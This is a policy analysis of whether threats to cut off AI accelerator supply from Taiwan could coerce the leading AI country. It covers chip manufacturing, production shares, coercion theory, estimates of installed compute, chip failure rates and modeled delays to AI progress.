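# How Long Can Threats to Chip Supply Restrain an AI Leader?

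## What does it mean to hold AI chip supply hostage?

Modern AI depends on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced ones, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. A handful of governments could therefore stop most new accelerators from reaching the leader, the country furthest ahead in AI, which most analysts take to be the United States. Such a stoppage is a cutoff, whether it results from destruction, blockade or a refusal to sell. A state that can threaten a cutoff (the holder) has compute-hostage leverage if the prospect of one is enough to change what the leader does.

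It is less obvious than the concentration of factories suggests how much leverage a threat to chip supply gives, and for how long. Both depend partly on how the industry works. A cutoff stops the supply of new chips, but those already in data centers keep running, perhaps for years.

### From a design to a data center

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, Google or AMD decide what the chip should do and use specialist software to turn that into a physical layout of circuits. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. The engineers draw the layout for one manufacturing process, following rules the factory supplies, so the company can't simply take a finished design to a rival manufacturer.

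The design files then go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers (thin discs, usually 300 millimeters across). Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. This process builds the transistors and the wiring between them in layers, over hundreds of steps. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip, so fabs compete on yield, the share of chips that work.

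The next step is packaging, in which the factory cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them and encases the good ones. Packaging has become a separate bottleneck for accelerators because the processor has to sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make and ship to TSMC. Joining the processor and memory is called advanced packaging. In Nvidia's H100, a standard accelerator of recent years, TSMC places the processor and six memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them.

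A cutoff could target any of these points. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, identified advanced packaging as the main constraint from late 2024 to early 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names memory as perhaps the tightest constraint by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value, which leaves little slack. A state that could stop memory deliveries would stop accelerator production without disrupting any fab.

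The finished accelerator goes onto a board, the board into a server and the server into a rack in a data center. From then on it needs about 1,000 watts of electricity, plus cooling and upkeep, but nothing more from TSMC.

### How much of it happens in Taiwan

By the usual estimate, fabs in Taiwan physically make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (the ones that calculate, as opposed to memory). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives this figure in *All-In on AI* (2026). Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, cites a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission of around 92% for logic chips below 10 nanometers, compared with 21% of the world's chipmaking capacity of all kinds. The nanometer numbers are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.

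Other estimates are lower. TrendForce, a market-research firm, reports an industry study that put Taiwan's share of production below 10 nanometers at 69% in 2022, with South Korea making the other 31%. A TrendForce release on Business Wire puts Taiwan at 68% of capacity in 2023, but that count starts at the older 16/14-nanometer generation. The same release puts Taiwan's share at nearly 80% for the generations that use extreme ultraviolet machines. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but they don't obviously explain how 69% and 92% can both describe chips below 10 nanometers, so anyone who quotes either figure should name its year and source.

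TSMC's share of chip production differs from Taiwan's, because TSMC now runs a fab in Arizona too. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, writes that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. For accelerators, the company's share matters most, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain and made up roughly 6% of the accelerators sold in 2025. For the chips an American AI company buys, a reasonable but rough estimate is that about nine in ten come from Taiwan.

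### Who could cut the supply, and how

A country could destroy its own fabs. Taiwan is the obvious case, and South Korea could in principle do the same to its memory plants. McKinney and Harris (2021) made the best-known proposal of this sort in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. They argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating an invasion of Taiwan (deterrence by denial) and should rely on making conquest ruinous for China (deterrence by punishment). Part of the punishment was a plan to wreck Taiwan's chip industry if China invaded, which Datacenter Dynamics' *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC* quotes as a "targeted scorched-earth strategy".

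McKinney and Harris aimed their threat at China, but the same explosives would also cut off the United States' supply of accelerators, so a Taiwanese government could in theory threaten its own protector. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, an article in The National Interest, argued that demolition might hurt Taiwan more than China, because the island's economy depends on the chip industry and its missiles need advanced chips. The article favored a chip embargo on China instead. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, thought quietly sabotaging key machines would be a more believable threat than blowing up the buildings.

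A supplier could also refuse to sell, and more states could make this threat. Taiwan could stop exporting finished accelerators, South Korea could withhold memory, and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, though the Stimson Center thinks the Dutch are unlikely to restrict Taiwan's access. Japanese firms supply equipment and materials. Japan and South Korea are middle powers, states with real economic or military weight but no leading AI developer of their own, and refusal is the only one of these threats that most such states could make without violence. China could also refuse to sell, since its companies supply almost all the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need. It has already experimented with this, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. TSMC has begun exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case of further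 Chinese restrictions, according to a Reuters report cited in Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

Some refusals to supply would take effect much faster than others. Without new memory, packaging lines would soon run out of parts. Without new lithography machines, the industry would stop growing, but existing machines would keep printing chips unless ASML also withdrew the engineers who maintain them. One advantage of refusing supply over blowing up factories is that the holder can reverse it. It can withhold a little, see what happens, and resume deliveries if the leader gives way.

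Finally, a state could attack or blockade fabs that it doesn't own. China is the main candidate. It has missiles and a navy that could close the sea routes, and its cyberattacks could slow production without an invasion. But other states might attack fabs too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports the view of Elbridge Colby, then the nominee for a senior Pentagon post, that destroying TSMC in an invasion shouldn't be left to Taiwan alone. An outside attacker loses less than the owner would, because the industry isn't its own, but it risks a war. A blockade is easier to reverse than the destruction of a fab, since it can end in a day and a ruined fab takes years to replace.

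### When a threat works

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such threats during the Cold War, most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing the other side into handing it over. Coercion depends on harm that hasn't happened yet. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with, and a state that has already bombed the fabs is in much the same position. Schelling also stressed that a threat must come with a believable promise to spare the target if it gives in.

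A simple expected-cost rule puts numbers on this. Let p be the chance, in the target's eyes, that the holder will carry out the threat if the target refuses. Let L be the loss the target would then suffer, and V the value to the target of whatever the holder wants it to give up. That might be a limit on its largest training runs, say, or a share of the profits from AI. The target yields when

p × L > V

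Suppose, using made-up figures, that a cutoff would cost the leader $2 trillion and the leader sees a 25% chance of one if it refuses a demand. Its expected loss from refusing is $500 billion, so it would grant the holder a concession worth $300 billion. If the leader then stockpiles enough chips that a cutoff would cost only $1 trillion, its expected loss falls to $250 billion and it refuses the same demand, even though the holder is just as willing to carry out the threat. The leader's decision changes when L, the cost of a cutoff, falls below V/p, the value of the concession divided by the probability of a cutoff, which here is $1.2 trillion. The window, the period in which a cutoff would still cost the leader enough to change its behavior, lasts as long as L stays above that threshold.

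Even if the leader were certain that refusal meant a cutoff (p = 1), the holder could extract no more than L, so once L falls below V the threat fails however resolved the holder is. Schelling's promise also matters, because the leader may risk losing the fabs even if it complies. Suppose it puts that risk at 15%, because China might move on Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Compliance then lowers the risk only from 25% to 15%. In the first example, that reduces the expected loss by $200 billion, which isn't worth a $300 billion concession. So p is strictly the extra risk that refusal brings. This weakens China's threats in particular, since China has a standing motive to attack that no concession on AI would remove.

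Owners may be reluctant to wreck their own industry, and Yadav and Reason judge that a Taiwanese threat to do so has limited credibility. But how long a believed threat stays effective depends on the size of the loss, so from here on this report holds p fixed and tracks L.

### The silicon shield, and a question from 2022

The idea that chips give Taiwan a hold over larger powers is older than the AI boom. The journalist Craig Addison named it in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, which argued that Taiwan's place in making computer hardware gave the United States and other rich countries strong reasons to prevent an attack on the island. The argument gained force as TSMC pulled ahead in advanced chips, but it also attracted doubters. Economic dependence doesn't automatically produce a military commitment, as Liu points out, and countries that depend on a chokepoint can try to develop alternatives.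 The United States tried to do this with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put tens of billions of dollars into American chip factories.

Addison's shield isn't quite a hostage threat, because Taiwan threatens nobody. China would do the damage, and the fear of that damage is supposed to bring the Americans in. The engineer Meng Kit Tang, writing for Ketagalan Media (2026), calls this a largely passive form of power, in contrast to deliberately withholding supply. Taiwan's government works hard to keep it passive. In September 2026, President William Lai presented the island as a partner that keeps its promises to supply the world, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that Taiwan signaled at a trade show the same week that it would share the benefits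 of its chip industry with friendly countries.

Opinions differ on how strong the shield is now. The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, which has made many in Taiwan nervous, but the Stimson Center argues that the rush into AI may tie the two countries more closely together in the meantime. Tang is gloomier, arguing that the more indispensable Taiwan becomes, the harder its customers try to depend on it less. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, accepts that the economic stake is growing but denies that it could justify a war with China. In terms of the rule, he thinks V is enormous when the concession is to fight. Others argue that the shield has become a target.

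All of them assume that losing the fabs would be a disaster for the leader. In 2022 a commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about war in Taiwan asked whether the world already had so much computing power that shutting down the fabs would make little difference. The commenter roughly calculated that if output doubled every eighteen months, the latest eighteen months of production would match all earlier production, which seemed too extreme to believe. The reply discussed supply chains but did not address this point.

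Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity AI chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At a steady rate of growth like that, the last nine months of deliveries make up about half of all the capacity ever delivered. A cutoff would therefore do a lot of harm to a leader that must keep adding capacity to stay ahead, but much less to one that only needs to keep running its existing chips, which increase in number each year.

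Four developments could push L down. The leader's installed base, the accelerators running in its data centers, keeps growing. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips worldwide by late 2025. Chips also stay useful for years, and the typical leading design was still training frontier models almost four years after its release. New fabs are opening outside Taiwan, although 13 of the nearly 20 facilities that Observer counts in TSMC's pipeline are on the island. Finally, AI may speed up research and industry, helping the leader get more out of old chips or replace lost fabs sooner.

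## How much computing power is already installed, and how long would it last?

A cutoff would leave the leader with the accelerators it already has. Nobody publishes a count of them. Chip companies disclose only some of their sales, and data-center owners seldom say which chips they have installed. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that mostly infers chip counts from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, which provide a check. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain, because they depend on indirect evidence.

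Epoch AI counts computing power as well as chips because a 2025 chip does several times the work of a 2022 one. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. These operations are arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which AI companies now use widely. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's older A100 is about 0.3.

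H100-equivalents measure chips by their specifications on paper. Real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which matter a lot for inference, the running of finished models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6× in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6×. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate how much the newest chips add, and how much a leader would lose if it could no longer get them.

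### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is also about 20 million, because many chips weaker than an H100 offset the powerful new ones. Most of the underlying estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The total omits chips from smaller designers and includes chips that owners have since retired, though Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference because most of the chips are so new.

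Not all of those chips were running. A seller such as Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the servers must then reach a data center and be installed. If this takes one quarter, the computing power in operation at the end of 2025 was what had been sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Both figures are based on an assumed delay, and nobody has counted the working servers.

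The total has grown very fast. The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, except that the figure for the end of 2025 is a later total of 20 million. The last row is a projection.

| Year | Added in the year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold by year end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | 2.9× |
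| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× | about 33 | about 53 | 2.6× |

Published growth rates for AI computing power differ partly because some measure the stock (everything sold so far) and others measure the flow (what the industry adds each year). The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the flow has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5× per year, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. An older estimate of 3.3× per year covers the period since 2022, so it includes that rush.

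The stock has lately grown faster than the flow because it started from almost nothing. The 5.3 million H100-equivalents added in 2024 were more than three times the total sold before then. By 2025 the stock was bigger, so even a much larger addition raised it by a smaller multiple. If the flow keeps growing 2.5× per year, the stock's growth will approach 2.5× too. If the flow slows, the stock's growth will slow later. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

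On the 2.5× trend, the total would have passed roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026 and would reach a little over 50 million by the end of the year. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about as fast in 2026 as it had in 2025, which would bring it to nearly 60 million. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs fit the lower estimate. Epoch AI puts them at about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the roughly 0.8 million in the January data for a year earlier. But TPUs are only one product line, and their sales jump when a new model arrives.

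Most of this computing power is in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset and a different method, attributed about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Smuggling changes the Chinese figure more than the American one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power there.

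If the 72% share also holds for chips in operation, the leader had between 8.6 and 11.5 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025.

### How much slack the leader has

In a cutoff, a country's total computing power matters less than what the country can do with it, and frontier AI companies currently use only part of that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-supplied AI developers had at the end of 2025.

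| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

"Use" here covers research, training and inference, including on rented chips. OpenAI's figure is more certain than Google DeepMind's or Meta's because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert that power into a mix of Nvidia chips. For the labs inside Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware they get.

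OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11% of the computing power running worldwide if that total was 16 million, and about 15% if it was 12 million. In May, Epoch AI judged that the five together probably had less than half. Their September medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total but 51% of the smaller one, so whether they have less than half depends on how quickly new chips go into service.

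If the American government pooled every running accelerator in the country behind OpenAI after a cutoff, the company's computing power would rise from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to between 8.6 and 11.5 million, or five to nearly seven times as much. Anthropic, which starts with less, would have seven to ten times as much if it were chosen instead. Merging only the five developers' existing shares would give OpenAI about 3.5 times its current computing power.

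OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, it would achieve the same five- to sevenfold increase in 14 to 16 months without pooling. Pooling is also a one-time gain, so a leader that used it on the first day of a cutoff would have nothing similar to draw on in the second year.

The theoretical multiple is larger if the whole pool is used for research. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its research share was about 0.87 million. The pool would be ten to thirteen times that size. But then no computing power would be left to run ChatGPT for its roughly one billion users, and the company would lose the income that pays for the research.

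Other users would also lose a great deal. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents it to other companies. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its computing power about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems (the software that chooses posts and advertisements). Both companies credit AI for recent growth in advertising, so shutting those systems down would hurt their main source of revenue. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and researchers using AI in biology and robotics would also lose their chips.

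How much computing power a government could pool in practice is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so agreements with a handful of companies would cover most of it. But the pool would mix Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips in many different places. Software written for one type needs work before it runs well on another, and a single training run needs fast connections between its chips. Inference and small experiments are easier to spread around, so a reasonable guess is that the full multiple would apply to them, but only part of it to the largest training runs.

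The market already does some of this reallocation. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion per year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, belonged to a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI). In a cutoff, prices would push chips toward whoever valued them most, even without a national project.

This slack is shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 15–20% of the world's running computing power. If their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. A growing stock makes the leader more resilient, but an increasing part of that stock is already doing frontier work, which leaves less to redirect.

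### Chips waiting for power

Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, 12 to 16 million were running, which left a stockpile of 4 to 8 million. These chips had left the seller but still needed assembly, a building, electricity or an installation crew. The industry sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, so the stockpile equaled one to two quarters of supply at that rate.

This figure is circular because it was calculated by assuming a one-to-two-quarter delay. The direct evidence is limited and mixed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to the first income from a chip, and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. That suggests a delay of one quarter or less at an efficient operator, but it excludes the time the chips spend with server assemblers beforehand. Lack of power can lengthen the delay. Satya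 Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, but he didn't say how many.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also excludes inventory that Nvidia and other designers haven't yet sold. Some of that inventory would be usable in a cutoff, so the stockpile available to American buyers could be somewhat larger than the number of chips sold but not yet operating.

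The stockpile would delay the effect of a supply cutoff on the leader. After deliveries stopped, data centers could keep installing chips for three to six months, raising the number running worldwide from 12–16 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. The delay would be the same length at any later date, but it would cover more chips because more would be sold each quarter. On the 2.5× trend, one quarter's sales in late 2026 would be about 10 million H100-equivalents, half of all the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

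The leader could deliberately build a larger reserve, but idle accelerators are expensive to hold. Computing power per dollar has improved by about 30% per year, so a chip loses a good part of its value during a year in a warehouse. While demand exceeds supply, holding a chip in reserve also means forgoing what some company would have paid to use it. It would probably be cheaper to stockpile spare parts, or to prepare buildings and power connections before the chips arrive, so that fewer accelerators are idle when a cutoff begins.

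### How often accelerators fail

The rest of the calculation depends on how long the installed chips last. People who argue about this often mean different things by a chip's life. It can end when the chip breaks, when the chip still works but costs more to run than it earns, or when developers stop using it to train the largest models, even if it remains profitable for everyday use.

The best-known estimate of breakage is that 9% of accelerators fail each year. It appeared in a 2024 Tom's Hardware article and is based on data from Meta. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100s that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to failures in the chips' high-bandwidth memory. That makes 220 chip failures in 54 days, a rate of about 1,490 a year, or 9% of the 16,384 chips.

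The 9% figure is rough, and Meta didn't publish it itself. Technicians can sometimes restart or repair hardware after an interruption, which would make permanent losses lower than 9%. But the H100s were fairly new at the time, and machines that run hot for years tend to fail more often as they age, which would make later losses higher.

If a constant 9% of the surviving chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after n years is 0.91 to the power n. That gives 75% after three years and 62% after five, and half the chips would still be working after about seven. The result depends heavily on the rate:

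| Yearly failure rate | Still working after 3 years | Still working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% |
| 9% | 75% | 62% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% |

The longest careful record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. It found that a GPU's reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed its heat, so its position in the cooling system and the jobs it ran affected how long it lasted.

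Titan's history is less reassuring than a steady 9% per year. Its GPUs were reworked three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards. Zimmer and colleagues (2018) reported that the laboratory replaced half of them between 2015 and 2017 because failures were rising. Losing half in about five years is a loss of roughly 13% per year, though the laboratory may have replaced some GPUs before they failed.

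Titan's failures came in a wave, which is more worrying for a leader in a cutoff. A weakness in one component can disable a large part of a fleet at about the same age. Titan's operators could order replacements, but a hidden defect in one generation of the leader's chips would show up when none were on sale, because most of the leader's chips would be only one or two years old when the cutoff began.

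Titan's failure rates don't apply directly to today's accelerators, because its GPUs were a much older design and ran cooler. They drew a few hundred watts each, while Nvidia's B300 draws 1,400. The finding about heat suggests that newer chips might wear out faster, but data centers have also improved their cooling. There is no public survival study of H100s or anything newer.

The most pessimistic claim, that a heavily used data-center GPU lasts one to two years, or three at most, has the weakest source. The same Tom's Hardware article took it from an investment newsletter, which attributed it to an unnamed AI specialist at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google told Tom's Hardware that the comments were inaccurate and didn't match its experience. Meta's data also count against the claim. If H100s lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 1,200 of Meta's 16,384 would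 have failed in 54 days, more than five times the number that did. The claim could still fit Meta's data if failures rise sharply in the second or third year, but an anonymous remark isn't enough evidence of that.

### When a working chip stops being worth running

Companies usually retire chips before they break. They must estimate a server's useful life in advance because accountants spread its cost over that period. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta raised its estimate for some of its servers to five and a half years. Because the two companies moved in opposite directions, these figures are weak evidence of how long chips last.

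Running an old accelerator is cheap compared with buying one. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a data center draws about twice the power rating of its chips. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 per year, while the chip itself cost around $25,000. So a company wouldn't normally switch off an H100 to save on electricity.

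The stronger reason to remove an old chip is that a better one could use the same power. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's B200 provides about 2.7 times as much computing power per watt as the A100 and about 1.5 times as much as the H100. An operator with a fixed power supply can therefore nearly triple its computing power by replacing A100s with B200s, and will do so while the A100s still work.

Chips must meet a stricter standard to remain useful for frontier training. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip design's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, defining frontier models as those among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward that had dropped out of use by the time of the analysis, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

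The sample is tiny. Each lifespan starts when the design goes on sale, so an H100 that a company bought two years after release had less of its frontier life left. It ends when a developer publishes the last frontier model trained on the design, which can be weeks or months after training ended, so the lifespans are slightly too long. Epoch AI treated a design as finished if no frontier model had used it for seven months, because 95% of the gaps between frontier runs on the same chip were shorter than that.

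More recent evidence suggests that the H100's generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper, remains useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of accelerators mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025, three years after the H100's launch. These clusters may lag behind the newest private ones, but developers evidently hadn't abandoned Hopper when a better generation came on sale.

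### How a cutoff changes a chip's useful life

All of these lifespans come from a market in which better chips kept arriving, and a cutoff would end that. Operators who would have replaced A100s with B200s would have no B200s to buy, so they would keep any accelerator that earned more than its power and upkeep cost. Rental prices would probably rise too, as they did by about 30% in early 2026, when supply was tight but still growing fast. The 3.9-year frontier life would also lengthen, because it measures how long a design can compete with its successors. If no American developer had a newer chip, the H100 would remain good enough for the largest American training runs. However, fabs outside Taiwan might still make some newer accelerators, and rivals with their own supply, such as Huawei's customers in China, could keep upgrading.

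So after a cutoff, physical failure would set the limit. Suppose sales had stopped at the end of 2025, and American data centers had then installed their 72% share of everything sold, about 14.4 million H100-equivalents. If 9% failed each year, they would have had 10.9 million left after three years and 9 million after five. That is about as much as the country was running at the cutoff, 8.6 to 11.5 million. Chips sold but not yet installed would have covered several years of breakdowns, but the leader would have lost the growth it was counting on.

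Operators could also slow the losses. The Titan study suggests that better cooling would help, and running chips below full power reduces their heat but also slows them. Technicians could salvage working boards, power supplies and network parts from servers that had failed for other reasons. This works best for common, interchangeable parts, which a leader that expected a cutoff could stockpile for far less than the price of complete accelerators.

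High-bandwidth memory, which caused a third of the chip failures Meta counted, is harder to replace. Its stacks share a package with the processor, so a memory failure usually means replacing the whole accelerator. Even if memory makers kept producing during the cutoff, the leader would need advanced packaging lines to turn their output into accelerators.

Memory would also limit the surviving chips. Developers increasingly want models that can handle long documents and long tasks, and those models need more memory for every calculation. An accelerator's memory is fixed, so as the leader adopted these models, some of its installed chips would have too little memory to use their full computing power, and only new hardware would fix that.

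## What does a leader lose when new chips stop arriving?

In a cutoff, the leader would mainly lose growth in its computing power. How much that matters depends on how fast its stock of chips was growing and how far the leader still has to go.

Let G be the factor by which the stock multiplies each year. If the stock is S today, it was S/G a year ago, so the share added in the last year is

1 − 1/G

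If a leader's stock of computing power triples each year, roughly the rate in 2025, two-thirds of the stock at the end of a year is that year's growth. At 1.5× growth, the share is one-third. If deliveries stop and 9% of the chips fail each year, a leader that expected its stock to triple annually has 30% of the computing power it had planned on after one year and 9% after two. A leader that expected 1.5× growth has 61% after one year and 37% after two.

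These results don't depend on the size of the stock, so a stock ten times larger gives no extra protection, relative to the leader's plans, if it is still tripling every year. The stock protects the leader much better when growth is slow, and growth could slow quickly. If companies added only as much computing power next year as they did last year, G would drop from 3 to about 1.7, and a year later to 1.4, even before counting failures. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion per year in 2026 and sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly afterwards.

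### How long a cutoff would delay the leader

Suppose the leader is working toward a particular capability, such as an AI system that can run long research projects unsupervised. The model below is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. Besides G, it needs three quantities:

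- K is how many times today's effective compute the leader still needs to reach its goal.
- A is the factor by which software efficiency improves each year.
- d is the rate at which the stock decays. Losing 9% of the chips per year corresponds to d = 0.094.

With new chips, effective compute grows by G × A each year. Without them, the software keeps improving but the chips gradually fail. The time to the goal in years, using natural logarithms, is therefore

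with supply: ln K / (ln G + ln A)

without supply: ln K / (ln A − d)

The difference between the two is the delay caused by the cutoff. As a check, if G and A are both 3, effective compute grows ninefold per year, so a tenfold increase should take slightly more than a year, and the formula gives 1.05 years. The table uses G = 3 and d = 0.094 throughout.

| Software gain per year (A) | Growth still needed (K) | Years with new chips | Years without | Delay |
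|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2× | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.5 months |
| 3× | 10× | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 years |
| 1.5× | 2× | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 years |
| 1.5× | 10× | 1.5 | 7.4 | 5.9 years |

A leader that already has all the effective compute it needs (K = 1) is not delayed. The delay is proportional to ln K, so a goal that needs 100 times today's effective compute is delayed twice as long as one that needs ten times.

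The rate of software progress affects the delay more than anything else in the table. Cutting the yearly software gain from 3× to 1.5× makes the delay almost five times longer, because after a cutoff only software is still growing. If software improved by only 10% per year, it would barely offset the failing chips and the leader would never reach its goal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates recent software gains at about 3.5× per year, but its 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

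The other inputs matter less while software is improving quickly. Lowering G to 2.5 shortens the 1.2-year delay by about a month. If 20% of the chips failed each year instead of 9%, the delay would grow to 1.6 years. But if software improved by only 1.5× per year, that higher failure rate would stretch the delay from 5.9 years to about 11. The true failure rate could be lower than 9%. In a blog post on chip lifespans, Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server.

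The model leaves out two things that would help the leader. First, it starts the cutoff when the last chip goes into service, but data centers would keep installing chips for three to six months after deliveries stopped. That would shorten the 1.2-year delay to about eight to eleven months, and six months of installations would eliminate the 4.5-month delay. Second, the leader could cover part of K by pooling chips that its companies now use for other things. If pooling supplied a fivefold increase, a leader that needed ten times its effective compute would need only one more doubling. The leader could also pool chips without a cutoff, though an emergency might make companies more willing to cooperate.

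### Does software keep improving without new chips?

The table assumes that a cutoff leaves the software gain unchanged. A cutoff may reduce that gain, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on the same chips.

Whitfill and colleagues built their model around this dependence. They assume that computing power for experiments, rather than the number of researchers, limits software progress, and that new ideas may get harder to find as software improves. In their model, halving the growth of computing power for research and training also halves the growth of an AI system's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

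They apply this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer, as in the table above, even though the forecast assumes slower growth and not a cutoff.

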